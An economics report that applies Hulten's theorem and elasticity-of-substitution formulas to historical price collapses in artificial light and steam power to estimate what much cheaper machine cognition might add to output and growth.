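# What past collapses in the cost of light, power, transport and computing predict about cheap machine cognition

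## How a cheaper input raises total output

Over the past two centuries, several of the economy's basic inputs, including artificial light, mechanical power, transport and computing, have become hundreds or thousands of times cheaper. Total output has grown much more steadily than these price drops would suggest. In computing, the most extreme case, a desktop computer now holds about 100 million times as many transistors as people had to work with in the 1970s, according to *A.I. and Our Economic Future* by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026). Conversable Economist (2026), a blog by the managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, reports that computing power became 100 million times cheaper in half a century. Yet US income per person has grown at roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years, both before and after computers arrived.

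In slides on the same subject, Jones allows that the great inventions may have kept growth from slowing, so steady growth does not prove that cheap computing achieved little. Nobody can observe a US economy without computers, so any estimate of their effect has to come from a calculation. The few formulas for this apply equally to machine cognition, meaning mental work done by AI systems, such as writing, coding, analysis and research. Whether machine cognition is one more cheap input or a replacement for labour depends largely on two quantities in these formulas: the share of the economy's work it can do, and how easily that work can substitute for the rest.

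### The first-order rule

Suppose an economy spends 2 percent of its income on an input whose price falls by 1 percent. Buyers can purchase everything they did before and have 0.02 percent of their income left. If they spend it on a little more of everything, real output rises by 0.02 percent. They will also shift some purchases toward the cheaper input, but for a small price change the shift adds almost nothing, because they had already chosen the best mix available to them.

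The general result is Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten proved in 1978. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, state it in terms of total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of capital and labour. When one producer's productivity rises by a small percentage, aggregate TFP rises by that percentage times the producer's sales as a fraction of GDP. In a competitive market higher productivity means a lower price, so the rule becomes:

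gain in output = cost share × percentage fall in price

An input's cost share is spending on it as a fraction of total spending or GDP. *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025) gives an example of the reverse case, in which a technology that accounts for 20 percent of all spending becomes 10 percent less productive and total output falls by 2 percent.

An economist who knows an input's sales can apply the theorem without knowing who supplies whom or how easily buyers can switch. That is why it underlies much of growth accounting, the practice of splitting measured growth into the contributions of each input and of productivity.

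The price that matters to the user is that of the service, such as an hour of light or a finished task. The fuel, chip or token that produces the service may become a thousand times cheaper while the price of the service falls much less, because these inputs are only part of its cost.

The rule is also exact only for small price changes, so a thousandfold fall has to be treated as a series of small cuts, with the rule applied to each. It takes about 687 successive cuts of 1 percent to make something a thousand times cheaper. If the cost share stays at 2 percent throughout, each cut raises output by 0.02 percent, and together they compound to about 15 percent. Applying the rule once to the whole fall would multiply 2 percent by 99.9 percent and give a rise of only about 2 percent.

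The share of output spent on an input usually changes when its price does, and for crude oil the change has been large. *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy*, an article from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, puts spending on oil at about 2 percent of world output in 1970, about 7.5 percent around 1980, and about 1 percent by 1999. Baqaee and Farhi use this change to re-estimate the damage from the oil shocks of the 1970s. They get a loss of 0.23 percent of world output using only the starting share, and 0.61 percent after allowing for the rise in the share. Their correction amounts to using the average of the shares before and after the shock, and the average of 2 and 7.5 percent is well over twice the starting share.

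### The elasticity of substitution

When an input gets cheaper, the elasticity of substitution, σ, determines how its share of total cost changes. σ measures how easily one input or task can replace another. It is the percentage by which the use of an input rises, relative to the others, when its relative price falls by 1 percent. At σ = 0 the proportions are fixed, as a car needs four wheels however cheap wheels become. Below 1, each input is essential and the scarcest one limits output. At exactly 1, use rises just enough to keep the cost share constant. Above 1, spending shifts toward the cheaper input, which can absorb nearly all of it if the price falls far enough.

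Economists often assume that σ is the same at every price, which gives the CES formula (for "constant elasticity of substitution"). Let s be the input's initial cost share and p its new price relative to the old, so that p is 0.001 after a thousandfold fall. Hold the price of everything else at 1. The cheapest way to produce a unit of output then costs

[(1−s) + s·p^(1−σ)]^(1/(1−σ))

and real output per unit of resources, relative to its starting level, is the inverse:

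[(1−s) + s·p^(1−σ)]^(−1/(1−σ))

This expression follows from a closed-form result in Baqaee and Farhi for an economy with one factor of production and the same elasticity throughout, when productivity is 1/p. At σ = 1 it becomes p^(−s). The formula gives the values below for an input with an initial share of 2 percent.

| Fall in price | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | output up 2.8% | up 4.7% | up 18% |
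| 1,000-fold | up 4.0% | up 15% | 21 times as large |
| 100 million-fold | up 4.1% | up 45% | 2 million times as large |

The elasticity, σ, affects output far more than the size of the price fall does. At σ = 0.5, a 100-million-fold fall raises output by about a tenth of a percentage point more than a thousandfold fall. With a thousandfold fall, output rises by 4 percent if σ is 0.5 and increases 21-fold if σ is 2.

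The reason is the input's share of spending. At σ = 0.5, users respond to the thousandfold fall in price by buying about 32 times as much of the input, so its share of spending falls from 2 percent to about 0.06 percent. The first tenfold cut delivers most of the gain, because later cuts lower the price of something people already spend very little on. At σ = 2, users buy nearly 48,000 times as much and the share rises to 95 percent. A further 1 percent cut in the input's price then has almost the same effect as cutting all prices by 1 percent.

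Historians can seldom observe σ directly, but they can often measure the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use of something rises when its price falls by 1 percent. The two numbers are close for an input with a small cost share, so whether total spending on the input rose or fell as its price collapsed is evidence about σ. This evidence is imperfect because rising incomes and newly invented uses also raise spending, which can make σ look higher than it is.

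Economic historians have also used a cruder measure, the social saving. This is the extra cost to society of doing without a technology in a given year, usually expressed as a share of GDP. The standard calculation prices the current quantity at the old cost. In the σ = 0.5 example, that would give about 64 percent of GDP, although the technology's true contribution is 4 percent. The estimate is too high because nobody would buy 32 times the old quantity at the old price. The measure is more reliable when price differences are modest.

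Most of the evidence suggests that the left-hand column of the table describes the real economy, at least for broad categories of input. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, set σ at 0.3 for substitution between tasks. They cite a meta-analysis of studies of capital and labour with a mean estimate of 0.3, along with newer papers that report values between 0.4 and 0.7. They treat these estimates as upper bounds because measured substitution between capital and labour includes the switching of whole tasks from workers to machines. The decline in computing's share of income since 2000 is further evidence for that column. Baqaee and Farhi report that studies of intermediate inputs find elasticities well below 1 and sometimes close to zero.

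These estimates may not apply to a price fall of a thousandfold or more, because they come from price changes of ordinary size and σ may not stay constant. σ also depends on how finely one divides the economy. Baqaee and Farhi note that firms within a sector tend to be substitutes even where sectors are complements. Their example is Walmart and electricity generation, which each have sales of about 4 percent of US GDP and so are equally important under Hulten's theorem. But shoppers could go to other stores if Walmart failed, whereas most factories and stores would stop without power.

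The same difference of scale is central to machine cognition. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a machine and a worker are perfect substitutes within any one task, so a machine that becomes cheap enough takes over that task completely. Between tasks, σ is below 1, so every task is essential, and one that stays slow or expensive is a weak link that limits output however cheap the others become. The phrase goes back to work by the economist Michael Kremer, who drew partly on the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, when a rubber seal failed. Because of weak links, AI could replace people entirely at coding while the economy as a whole gains rather little from it.

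### When an input becomes free

Jones and Tonetti push this logic to its limit by asking what happens if some tasks cost nothing at all. They divide the economy's tasks into a group that becomes free, with output F, and a remaining group, with output R. Total output Y satisfies

Y^((σ−1)/σ) = a·R^((σ−1)/σ) + b·F^((σ−1)/σ)

where a and b are fixed weights. When σ is below 1 the exponent is negative, so as F grows without limit the last term goes to zero. New output is then a^(σ/(σ−1))·R, which is finite. To remove the unknown weight a, they use the fact that in a competitive economy the remaining tasks' initial cost share, 1−s, equals a·(R/Y)^((σ−1)/σ). Substituting gives the ratio of new output to old:

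(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software accounts for about 2 percent of US GDP. At σ = 0.5 the exponent is 1, and unlimited free software would raise GDP by about 2 percent. Jones's slides give a general rule that infinite amounts of a task raise GDP by that task's share, but the rule holds only near σ = 0.5. At 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, the gain is below 1 percent.

It may seem odd that infinitely cheap software adds 2 percent when the table above gave 4 percent for a mere thousandfold fall with the same share and the same σ. The difference lies in what happens to the people and machines that used to do the work. Jones and Tonetti's formula leaves the resources in the remaining tasks unchanged, so the programmers, in effect, stop producing anything. Suppose instead that they move to the remaining tasks at no loss. Those tasks had a fraction 1−s of the economy's resources and now have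 all of them, so R rises by a factor of 1/(1−s). Multiplying that into the formula raises the exponent by 1, from σ/(1−σ) to 1/(1−σ):

(1/(1−s))^(1/(1−σ))

This version is this report's own calculation, not an estimate by Jones and Tonetti. Setting p = 0 in the CES formula gives the same answer. Both versions also follow from two cases that Baqaee and Farhi solve, if productivity in one sector goes to infinity. In one case labour cannot move between producers, and in the other it moves freely.

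For a 2 percent share the choice hardly matters in absolute terms. For larger shares it matters a great deal.

| Share of the economy that becomes free | σ = 0.3, resources stay put | σ = 0.3, resources move | σ = 0.5, resources stay put | σ = 0.5, resources move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | up 0.9% | up 2.9% | up 2.0% | up 4.1% |
| One-third | up 19% | up 78% | up 50% | up 125% |
| 95% | 3.6 times | 72 times | 20 times | 400 times |

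Jones and Tonetti estimate that cognitive labour receives roughly one-third of GDP. Their headline estimate is that making all of it free would raise GDP by less than a fifth, assuming that the people displaced add nothing elsewhere. That assumption seems too pessimistic in the long run, but assuming that people can move freely into other work is clearly too optimistic, since an accountant does not become an electrician overnight, or at the same level of skill. The actual gain should lie between the estimates based on these two assumptions, and closer to the higher one the longer people have to adjust.

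The bottom row is the most relevant to whether machine cognition replaces labour. Even with σ well below 1, the gain becomes enormous as the free share approaches the whole economy, because 1/(1−s) grows without limit as the weak links that restrain output disappear.

### Distorted markets and new uses

Hulten's theorem also assumes an efficient economy, in which the price of each good measures what one more unit of it is worth to society. Where a monopolist charges well above cost, buyers use too little of the product, and getting more of it to them is worth more than its share of spending suggests. The monopolist may also keep a fall in cost as profit, in which case the price of the service barely moves. *Rigidity and default in production networks* (2026) models firms that borrow and have only partial information about the shocks that will hit them. In that model the theorem fails whenever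 debt is costly in at least one sector, and a sector's effect on welfare can exceed its sales share even for a small shock. Whether the rule's estimate is too low or too high depends on which market is distorted and how.

New uses are a larger problem for the historical cases. The formulas start from an input's initial cost share, s, and if nobody buys the input yet, s = 0 and the CES formula gives no gain at any price. This matters most for a general-purpose technology, meaning one that improves for decades, is used in most industries and prompts further inventions in them. Much of its eventual value comes from applications that do not exist when its price begins to fall.

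Jones and Tonetti estimate how much the spread of machines to new tasks has contributed to growth. They model a US private business sector in which machines improved at their historical rate after 1950 but never took over any task that people were still doing in that year. In this scenario, they estimate, at least 87 percent of the growth in total factor productivity between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened. In their account, most growth came from automating more tasks, because when machines improve only at a fixed set of tasks, the remaining tasks soon limit output.

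The idea is persuasive, but the estimate is sensitive to its assumptions. If σ is 0.1 instead of 0.3, the lost growth falls to 57 percent. Jones and Tonetti also used a language model, ChatGPT's Deep Research, to identify which tasks machines had taken over in each decade. If automation went only half as fast as its output indicates, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than workers drops from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, which leaves little for the spread of machines to explain. For the historical cases, the safer lesson is to check how far the uses of an input changed as it became cheap, and to distrust any calculation that relies on the initial cost share.

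### Levels, growth rates and takeoff

All the gains described so far are one-time increases in the level of output. An economy that becomes 4 percent richer because of a cheap input stays 4 percent richer, but then grows at the same rate as before. If the gain is spread over fifty years, it adds about 0.08 percentage points to annual growth during that period, which would be very hard to see in a series that averages 2 percent and fluctuates with recessions. A 15 percent gain over the same period adds about 0.28 points. Higher output also pays for more investment, which in standard growth models raises the eventual gain by roughly half, though this is also a one-time increase.

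A price that keeps falling can raise the growth rate lastingly, depending on σ. If the price falls by 13 percent every year, the input becomes about a thousand times cheaper in fifty years. With an initial share of 2 percent, it adds about 0.28 percentage points to growth in the first year, whatever the value of σ. At σ = 1 the contribution stays at that level for as long as the price keeps falling. By the fiftieth year it falls to less than 0.01 points at σ = 0.5 and rises to about 13 points at σ = 2. Growth can also become self-reinforcing if the cheap input helps people find new ideas and those ideas improve the input further.

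Growth of world output on that scale, far above anything on record, is called explosive growth. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a study for the funder then named Open Philanthropy, sets the threshold at 30 percent a year. That is about ten times the pace of today's advanced economies, and output growing that fast doubles in under three years. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, use the same figure but require world output to exceed 130 percent of its highest level in any previous year, which excludes a recovery from a disaster. Their case for explosive growth depends on AI that can replace human labour across most or all tasks, so that the economy can build more workers as it now builds more machines.

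Takeoff is a period in which AI capabilities rise very fast because AI systems do the research that improves AI. The term does not refer to output. In the loop described in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, systems able to do all the work of AI research produce more capable systems, which then do the research better. Definitions differ on speed. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes an acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less, while AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* allows for months to years. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* uses a definition that is easier to measure, based on the time between AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them.

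The word "could" in that definition separates takeoff from explosive growth. AI might become able to do every cognitive task within a year, yet output might rise only modestly if physical work, regulation or the slow reorganisation of firms remained weak links. Evidence about how quickly past price collapses raised GDP is therefore directly relevant to forecasts of explosive growth, but relevant to takeoff only where AI research has weak links of its own.

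## Artificial light: a 3,000-fold fall in price since 1800

Light is a convenient first case because an hour of light at a given brightness is much the same good whether it comes from a candle or an LED. Historians can trace its price in Britain back to about 1300, though most of the fall came after 1800. The most useful British figures are in Fouquet and Pearson's *The Long Run Demand for Lighting* (2012), which estimates that the real price of light fell more than 3,000-fold between 1800 and 2000.

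Their unit is the lumen-hour. A lumen measures how fast a lamp gives off visible light. A wax candle emits about 13 lumens and a sixty-watt filament bulb about 700, so a candle that burns for an hour yields 13 lumen-hours. Households bought candles, gas or electricity rather than lumen-hours, so Fouquet and Pearson have to calculate the price:

price of light = price of fuel ÷ efficiency of the lamp

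Efficiency here means lumen-hours per kilowatt-hour of energy. Around 1800, tallow, the animal fat in ordinary candles, cost about £5,000 per tonne of oil equivalent in the prices of 2000, or 43 pence per kilowatt-hour. Dividing this by Fouquet and Pearson's price of light, £8,000 per million lumen-hours, gives an efficiency of about 54 lumen-hours per kilowatt-hour for candles. That is between the figures in Our World in Data's *Light at Night*, which are 28 for 1700 and 80 for 1900.

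By 2000 the average British lamp gave about 25,000 lumen-hours per kilowatt-hour, and a million lumen-hours cost £2.50, which implies that electricity cost about 6 pence per kilowatt-hour. By this report's arithmetic, cheaper energy made light about seven times cheaper, and better lamps made it more than 450 times cheaper again, so fuel prices alone would show only a small part of the fall.

### From tallow to LEDs

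Town gas, made from coal, reached British cities in the early 1800s. The first gas lamps were only about twice as efficient as candles, but they kept improving. *Consumer Surplus from Energy Transitions* (Fouquet, 2017) gives 130 lumen-hours per kilowatt-hour for a typical lamp of the late 1820s and 870 for a 1916 lamp with a Welsbach mantle, a mesh that glows in the flame. A million lumen-hours of gaslight cost £2,700 in 1830 and £40 in 1920.

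Gas overtook candles as the main source of light by about 1850, but many households could not afford the pipes until the 1890s, when suppliers introduced coin-operated meters. From the 1860s poorer families used kerosene, which needed only a cheap, portable lamp. Kerosene never supplied more than a fifth of the country's light.

Edison's and Swan's filament bulbs went on sale in the 1880s. Gas companies responded with much better lamps, and electric light became cheaper than gas only in the 1920s, after the tungsten filament arrived and the price of power fell. The filament bulb changed little after the 1930s. Compact fluorescent bulbs, which are about five times as efficient, spread slowly from the 1990s.

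Many offices and factories had better lamps than this history of household bulbs suggests. In *The World's Appetite for Light*, Tsao, Waide and Saunders (2008) argue that the British figure of 25,000 lumen-hours per kilowatt-hour for 2000 gives filament bulbs too much weight. They substitute 54,000, the average for the richer European countries in 2005, which makes the fall in the price of light over the two centuries nearly 7,000-fold. An LED produces about 66,000, and Fouquet puts the cost of a million lumen-hours from LEDs at under £1. Our World in Data gives an average British price of £2.15 in 2023, though that average also reflects older lamps and the price of electricity.

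### Light's share of income

The first four columns below come from Fouquet and Pearson, with money in pounds of the year 2000. The last column is this report's calculation. In 1900, for example, the average person used 0.255 million lumen-hours at £250 per million, which cost £64, or 2.0 percent of an income of £3,200.

| Year | Price per million lumen-hours | Income per person | Lumen-hours used per person | Light's share of income |
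|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | £8,000 | £1,750 | 1,100 | 0.5% |
| 1850 | £2,600 | £1,500 | 13,000 | 2.3% |
| 1900 | £250 | £3,200 | 255,000 | 2.0% |
| 1950 | £18 | £5,400 | 3.1 million | 1.0% |
| 2000 | £2.50 | £17,000 | 13 million | 0.2% |

The average person in 1800 used as much light as one candle burning for 14 minutes a night. In 2000, the average person used as much as a 100-watt filament bulb burning for 22 hours a day, based on the rating of about 1,600 lumens per bulb in Our World in Data's *The price for lighting in the United Kingdom*.

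The previous section's cost-share rule extends to a large fall in price if the average share is multiplied by the natural logarithm of the fall, which adds up many small cuts. Between 1850 and 1900 the price of light fell 10.4-fold, and the natural logarithm of 10.4 is 2.34. The share averaged 2.1 percent, so the result is 2.1 percent times 2.34, or about 5 percent. The results for each half-century, also calculated for this report, are as follows.

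| Period | Average share | Fall in price | Gain in real income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1850 | 1.4% | 3.1-fold | 1.5% |
| 1850–1900 | 2.1% | 10.4-fold | 5.0% |
| 1900–1950 | 1.5% | 13.9-fold | 4.0% |
| 1950–2000 | 0.6% | 7.2-fold | 1.2% |

The four gains compound to about 12 percent. Over the same 200 years, income per person rose nearly tenfold. If light had stayed at its 1800 price, income per person in 2000 would have been roughly £15,100 instead of £17,000. Even in its best half-century, cheaper light added only about 0.1 percentage points a year to growth of 1.5 percent.

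The share of income spent on light in 1800 is the least certain number in the calculation. Fouquet and Pearson say in their text that it was about 1 percent before doubling around 1850, while Fouquet's later paper puts spending at around 2 percent of GDP in the nineteenth century. Starting from 2 percent would raise the total gain only from 12 to 13 percent. The calculation also leaves out the cost of lamps, which matters more. Tsao and his co-authors assume that lamps and fittings add a third to the cost of energy, which would make the gain about 17 percent. Their correction to lamp efficiency in 2000 more than doubles the overall price fall but adds only half a percentage point to the gain, because people spent so little on light by then.

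### Has the share been constant?

Tsao and colleagues reached a different conclusion about spending. They collected estimates of light use for Britain since 1700 and for several other countries in recent decades, along with an estimate for the two billion people who had no grid electricity in 1999. One formula fits them all closely:

light used per person = 0.0072 × income per person ÷ price of light

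If this is right, people have spent about 0.72 percent of their income on light for three centuries, whatever its price. Their use of light would then rise in proportion to income and in inverse proportion to price, which corresponds to an elasticity of substitution (σ) of about 1.

The fit is less informative than it looks, because light use in these data varies by a factor of 230,000 and a threefold difference in the share is hard to see on a chart with that range. The paper's range for the share is 0.39 to 1.30 percent. Multiplying out its British figures gives shares of 1.7 percent in 1800, 0.5 in 1850, 2.1 in 1900, 1.0 in 1950 and 0.3 in 2000. A blog post on a later version of the paper, *Tsao & Waide* (2010), drew a curve through the same points that bends downward at high incomes, and noted that the paper had not tested such alternatives.

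In these figures the share is higher in 1800 than in 1850, the reverse of Fouquet and Pearson's table, so it is uncertain when the share rose. In both sets, it falls steeply after 1900. The choice between them hardly affects the contribution to growth. The half-century calculation gives 11 percent with the British figures from Tsao and his co-authors, but only 6 percent with a constant share of 0.72 percent.

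### How demand responded

Fouquet and Pearson's table shows that the response of light use to income and price was not constant. If use had risen in proportion to income and to the fall in price, it would have grown less than 60-fold in the nineteenth century and about 500-fold in the twentieth. It actually grew more than 200-fold in the nineteenth and about 50-fold in the twentieth.

They separated the effects of price and income with a vector error-correction model, a statistical method for series that drift together over long periods. They fitted it to every fifty-year window from 1715–1765 to 1958–2008, then estimated each year's elasticity by averaging the results from all the windows that include that year. The estimated price elasticity of demand is about 1.2 until the 1840s, peaks near 1.7 in the 1860s and drops below 1 after 1900. They summarise it as 0.5 to 0.7 for the twentieth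 century. The estimated income elasticity, the percentage by which use rises when income rises by 1 percent, climbs from about 0.7 to more than 3 in the 1880s and 1890s, then falls to 1.0 in the 1950s and 0.3 by 2000.

When the price elasticity of demand for light was above 1, more efficient lamps increased total fuel use, as the economist William Stanley Jevons had predicted for coal engines. After 1900, more efficient lamps saved energy, though less than the efficiency gains alone would suggest.

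The peak is not very reliable. For much of 1850–1870 the model gave income elasticities between about −2 and −10, which would mean that people bought far less light as their incomes rose. The authors could not explain these results and excluded them. They also had no usable series for lamp prices and acknowledge that the elasticities may be artefacts of the method.

The timing is also a problem. Their elasticities for 1850 to 1900 imply that use per person rose about 250-fold, by this report's arithmetic, but in their table it rose 20-fold. In the table, use was most responsive before 1850, when it rose 12-fold although the price fell only threefold and incomes dropped. It seems safer to rely on the broad pattern, in which demand was very responsive at some point in the nineteenth century and much less so in the twentieth.

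### Saturation

The most natural explanation for the later decline is that people had most of the light they wanted. Tsao and his co-authors treat a person's use of light as the product of brightness, hours and lit area. For the United States in 2001, they estimate about 500 lumens per square metre, for 5,840 waking hours a year, over 46 square metres per person. That gives about 134 million lumen-hours per person per year, close to actual use.

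Hours of lighting can hardly rise, because people sleep in the dark, but brightness and lit area have more room to grow. An overcast day is ten times as bright as an office, and people might like to light much larger spaces, especially outdoors. For these reasons the authors thought in 2008 that saturation might be far off, and they saw no sign of it in their data. Tsao, Saunders and colleagues left the question open in their 2010 slides for the World Bank, *Lighting Technologies, Costs & Energy Demand*, which include one scenario in which the constant share continues and another in which demand levels off.

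The evidence now favours the view that light use levels off, at least in rich countries. Fouquet and Pearson describe British use as relatively flat in the last quarter of the twentieth century, although incomes were rising. If people spent a fixed share of their income on light, more efficient lamps would save no energy, because people would buy proportionally more light. But the International Energy Agency reports that the first wave of LEDs reduced energy use worldwide.

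Saturation also limits the gains from further price cuts. With spending on light at 0.2 percent of income and σ at 0.5, the formulas in the previous section imply that free light would raise output by less than half a percent.

This would have been hard to foresee from early data. A forecaster in 1850 who had Fouquet and Pearson's figures for the previous fifty years and assumed a constant σ would have estimated it at about 2.3, because lighting's share of spending had risen from 0.5 to 2.3 percent while the price fell threefold. Given the actual fall in price by 2000, the formula would then have predicted that lighting would take up more than 99 percent of all spending. Even if the share had started at 1 percent instead of 0.5, the prediction would have been about 80 percent. Rising spending on a newly cheap input shows that demand is elastic at that stage, but it is weak evidence of what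 demand will be like after the price has fallen another thousandfold.

### Growth that price indexes missed

The Yale economist William Nordhaus argued that figures such as the tenfold rise in real income used in the comparison above are unreliable, and he took light as his example. Statisticians calculate real income by dividing money income by a price index, so they will understate growth if the index misses a fall in prices.

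A conventional price index tracks the prices of products such as a pound of candles, a cubic foot of gas or a kilowatt-hour of electricity. If a new lamp gets twice as much light from a kilowatt-hour, the index does not change, because the price of a kilowatt-hour has not changed. When households move from gas to electricity, statisticians usually join the new price series to the old one at the point of the switch, so the index also omits the saving from switching.

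In *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, Nordhaus (1994) built an index of the price of illumination itself, going back to Babylonian times. Compared with this index, traditional price indexes overstated the growth in the price of light since the start of the nineteenth century by a factor of 900 to 1,600, and understated the growth in the output of light by the same factor.

He also expressed the price in hours of work, which avoids the need for a general price index. Equitable Growth's *Understanding Economic Growth* (2014) gives his results for the light a 75-watt bulb produces in one hour. A Babylonian had to work 41 hours for that much light, an American colonist at the time of the Revolution about five hours, and an American with a compact fluorescent bulb in 1992 less than a second.

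Nordhaus concluded that wages and output since the Industrial Revolution may have grown much faster than the statistics record. The error from light alone is limited by light's share of income, which averaged 1.4 percent in Britain over the four half-centuries. If the British price index was wrong about light by a factor of 900 to 1,600, real income in 2000 was 10 to 11 percent higher than the figures suggest, by this report's arithmetic. Income would have risen nearly elevenfold since 1800 instead of nearly tenfold, an extra 0.05 percentage points of growth a year. This correction is mostly the same 12 percent gain from cheaper light, which the official figures would have failed to record, so the two can't be added together.

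The argument is much stronger if light is typical. Suppose price indexes were wrong by a factor of 1,000 for goods that make up a tenth of spending. After 200 years, true income would be twice the measured figure, and growth would have been about 0.35 percentage points a year faster. If such goods made up a third of spending, true income would be ten times the measured figure.

But light was probably an extreme case. According to figures that Fouquet and Pearson quote, its price fell about 30-fold during the nineteenth century, while the cost of heating fell by 40 percent and the cost of passenger travel fell threefold. The size of the overall error remains unknown, because many things that people buy today did not exist in 1800 and so have no earlier price to compare.

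Nordhaus therefore gives good reason to think that people in rich countries gained more from two centuries of innovation than the usual figures show, but much less reason to think that cheap light in particular drove growth. Errors in the price of light also could not have hidden a burst of growth, since the largest contribution in any half-century was about 0.1 percentage points a year.

### What light made possible

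Spending on light may also understate its value because light made many other activities possible. Before the middle of the eighteenth century, most people spent their nights in near-complete darkness. Gaslight made it much easier to work, study and socialise after sunset, and street lighting encouraged the growth of cities and reduced crime. People had often slept in two separate periods during long winter nights, but they began sleeping in one as evenings filled with other activities.

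Spending on light reflected much of this value. A mill owner would pay more for gas that let him run a night shift, and a student would pay more for a lamp that let her read longer. The half-century calculation includes such new uses to the extent that they raised spending on light.

Fouquet tried to measure the whole benefit to buyers, including what they would have paid above the market price. To estimate what people in 1900 would have paid for their first few hours of light, he took the high price people had paid when they used only that much and scaled it up for later income growth. Repeating this for larger quantities traces out a demand curve, and the area between the curve and the actual price is the consumer surplus. He finds that the surplus from lighting rose from 1 percent of GDP in 1800 to 10 percent in 1900 and 13 percent in 1950, then declined. The method assumes that tastes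 stayed constant for two centuries. It also depends on income elasticities like those above, and the evidence for these is weak in the decades when they were highest. Still, his estimate of the benefit, which includes value that spending leaves out, is about the same size as the one the simple rule gives.

Neither method counts benefits to people other than the buyer, such as safer streets or the inventions of someone who learned to read by lamplight. Both also leave out harms such as air pollution. Fouquet cites an estimate that pollution from heating, transport and lighting together cost Britain close to 10 percent of GDP in the late nineteenth century. *A historical perspective on energy innovation* (Fouquet, 2026) finds that consumers' gains from new energy technologies took decades to build up and that the rich benefited far more than others.

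For cheap light to explain half of the growth in British income since 1800, its net benefits to third parties would have to be almost nine times its benefits to buyers. Fouquet and Pearson tested for effects in both directions and found that income affected the use of light, but they found no effect of lighting on income. This result is only weak evidence against large indirect benefits, because a contribution to income growth of 0.1 percentage points a year would be very hard to detect in data this rough.

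## Steam, engines and the horse: cheap mechanical power

Mechanical power became cheaper much more slowly than light did. In Britain, light was 32 times cheaper in 1900 than in 1800, but steam power became only about four times cheaper between 1800 and 1910. Yet historians of the Industrial Revolution write far more about steam than about light, and economic historians have put more work into measuring its effects.

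Thomas Newcomen's engine, which pumped water out of mines from 1712, wasted most of its heat because each stroke cooled the cylinder and the next had to warm it again. James Watt patented an engine in 1769 that condensed the steam in a separate vessel, so the cylinder stayed hot. Later engines ran at high pressure and got more work out of the same coal. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, gives the coal needed to deliver one horsepower for an hour as about 30 pounds for Newcomen's engine, 12.5 for Watt's, 5 for the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century and 2 for those of the early twentieth. (His text has "per year", which must be a slip for "per hour".)

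Besides coal, a mill owner paid for the engine, the interest on it and the men who ran it. The second column below gives the full annual cost of one horsepower, in the money of the day, for a textile mill in a district with cheap coal. The 1760 figure is for a Newcomen engine at a mine, because no mills used steam yet.

| Year | Annual cost of one steam horsepower | Steam horsepower in Britain | Water horsepower in Britain |
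|---|---|---|---|
| 1760 | £33.5 | 5,000 | 70,000 |
| 1800 | £20.4 | 35,000 | 120,000 |
| 1830 | £20.4 | 160,000 | 160,000 |
| 1850 | £13.4 | about 490,000 | – |
| 1870 | £8.0 | 2.06 million | 230,000 |
| 1907–10 | £4.0 | 9.66 million | 178,000 |

The cost of steam power fell about eightfold in nominal terms, and Crafts's annual rates compound to a real fall of about 12-fold. The decline paused between 1800 and 1830, when the cost of the engine itself rose from £56 to £60 per horsepower, before falling to £15 by 1910.

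### What steam added to growth

Crafts splits steam's contribution to growth in output per worker into two parts. The first is capital deepening, the effect of each worker having more steam power. It equals the growth of steam horsepower per worker multiplied by steam engines' share of national income. The second is TFP growth in supplying steam power, which he measures by the fall in its real cost.

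From 1870 to 1910, horsepower per worker grew by 3.9 percent a year and the engines' income share was 2.2 percent, so capital deepening added 0.09 percentage points a year to growth. Over those forty years, the real annual cost of a horsepower fell from £7.9 to £4.0. A saving of £3.9 on each of 9.66 million horsepower comes to about £37.7 million, or 1.84 percent of GDP. Spread over the period, that adds another 0.05 points a year, for a total of 0.14. Crafts's similar calculation for railways, which at first ran entirely on steam, gives the following results in percentage points of growth a year.

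| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

His figures for GDP and labour imply that output per worker grew by roughly 0.4 percent a year from 1780 to 1831 and 1.15 percent from 1831 to 1873. Steam therefore accounted for about a twentieth of this growth in the first period and a quarter in the second, when most of its contribution came from railways.

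Over the whole 150 years, stationary engines raised output per worker by about 10 percent, close to the 12 percent gain from cheaper light. But only about 4 percentage points of the engines' contribution came from the fall in the cost of power. The rest is the return on the capital invested in engines, which investors could have put into something else. In an earlier paper, *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution*, Crafts (2002) notes that a social saving leaves this return out, while growth accounting credits all of it to the new technology. He suspects that many economists would want an answer in between.

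The early figures are rough. Crafts assumes no TFP growth in steam power between 1800 and 1830, although his cost data imply a slight decline and Cornish engines were improving. He reports that no plausible alternative would change his main conclusions. That seems right, because steam was then such a small part of the economy.

A more serious omission is spillovers, the productivity gains in other industries that the price of steam power does not reflect. Crafts follows earlier historians in treating these as negligible before 1850. They may have been much larger afterwards, when the more efficient Corliss engine helped manufacturers build bigger plants in bigger cities and steamships cut the cost of trade. If so, including them would raise the estimate of steam's total contribution but place even more of it after 1850.

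### Eighty years of delay

Crafts puts the lag between Watt's engine and its main effect on productivity at about 80 years, twice the lag for electricity in the United States. The main reason is that water power, which needed no coal, remained cheaper than steam for most users for decades. In the United States, steam became cheaper than water in most places only in the 1850s.

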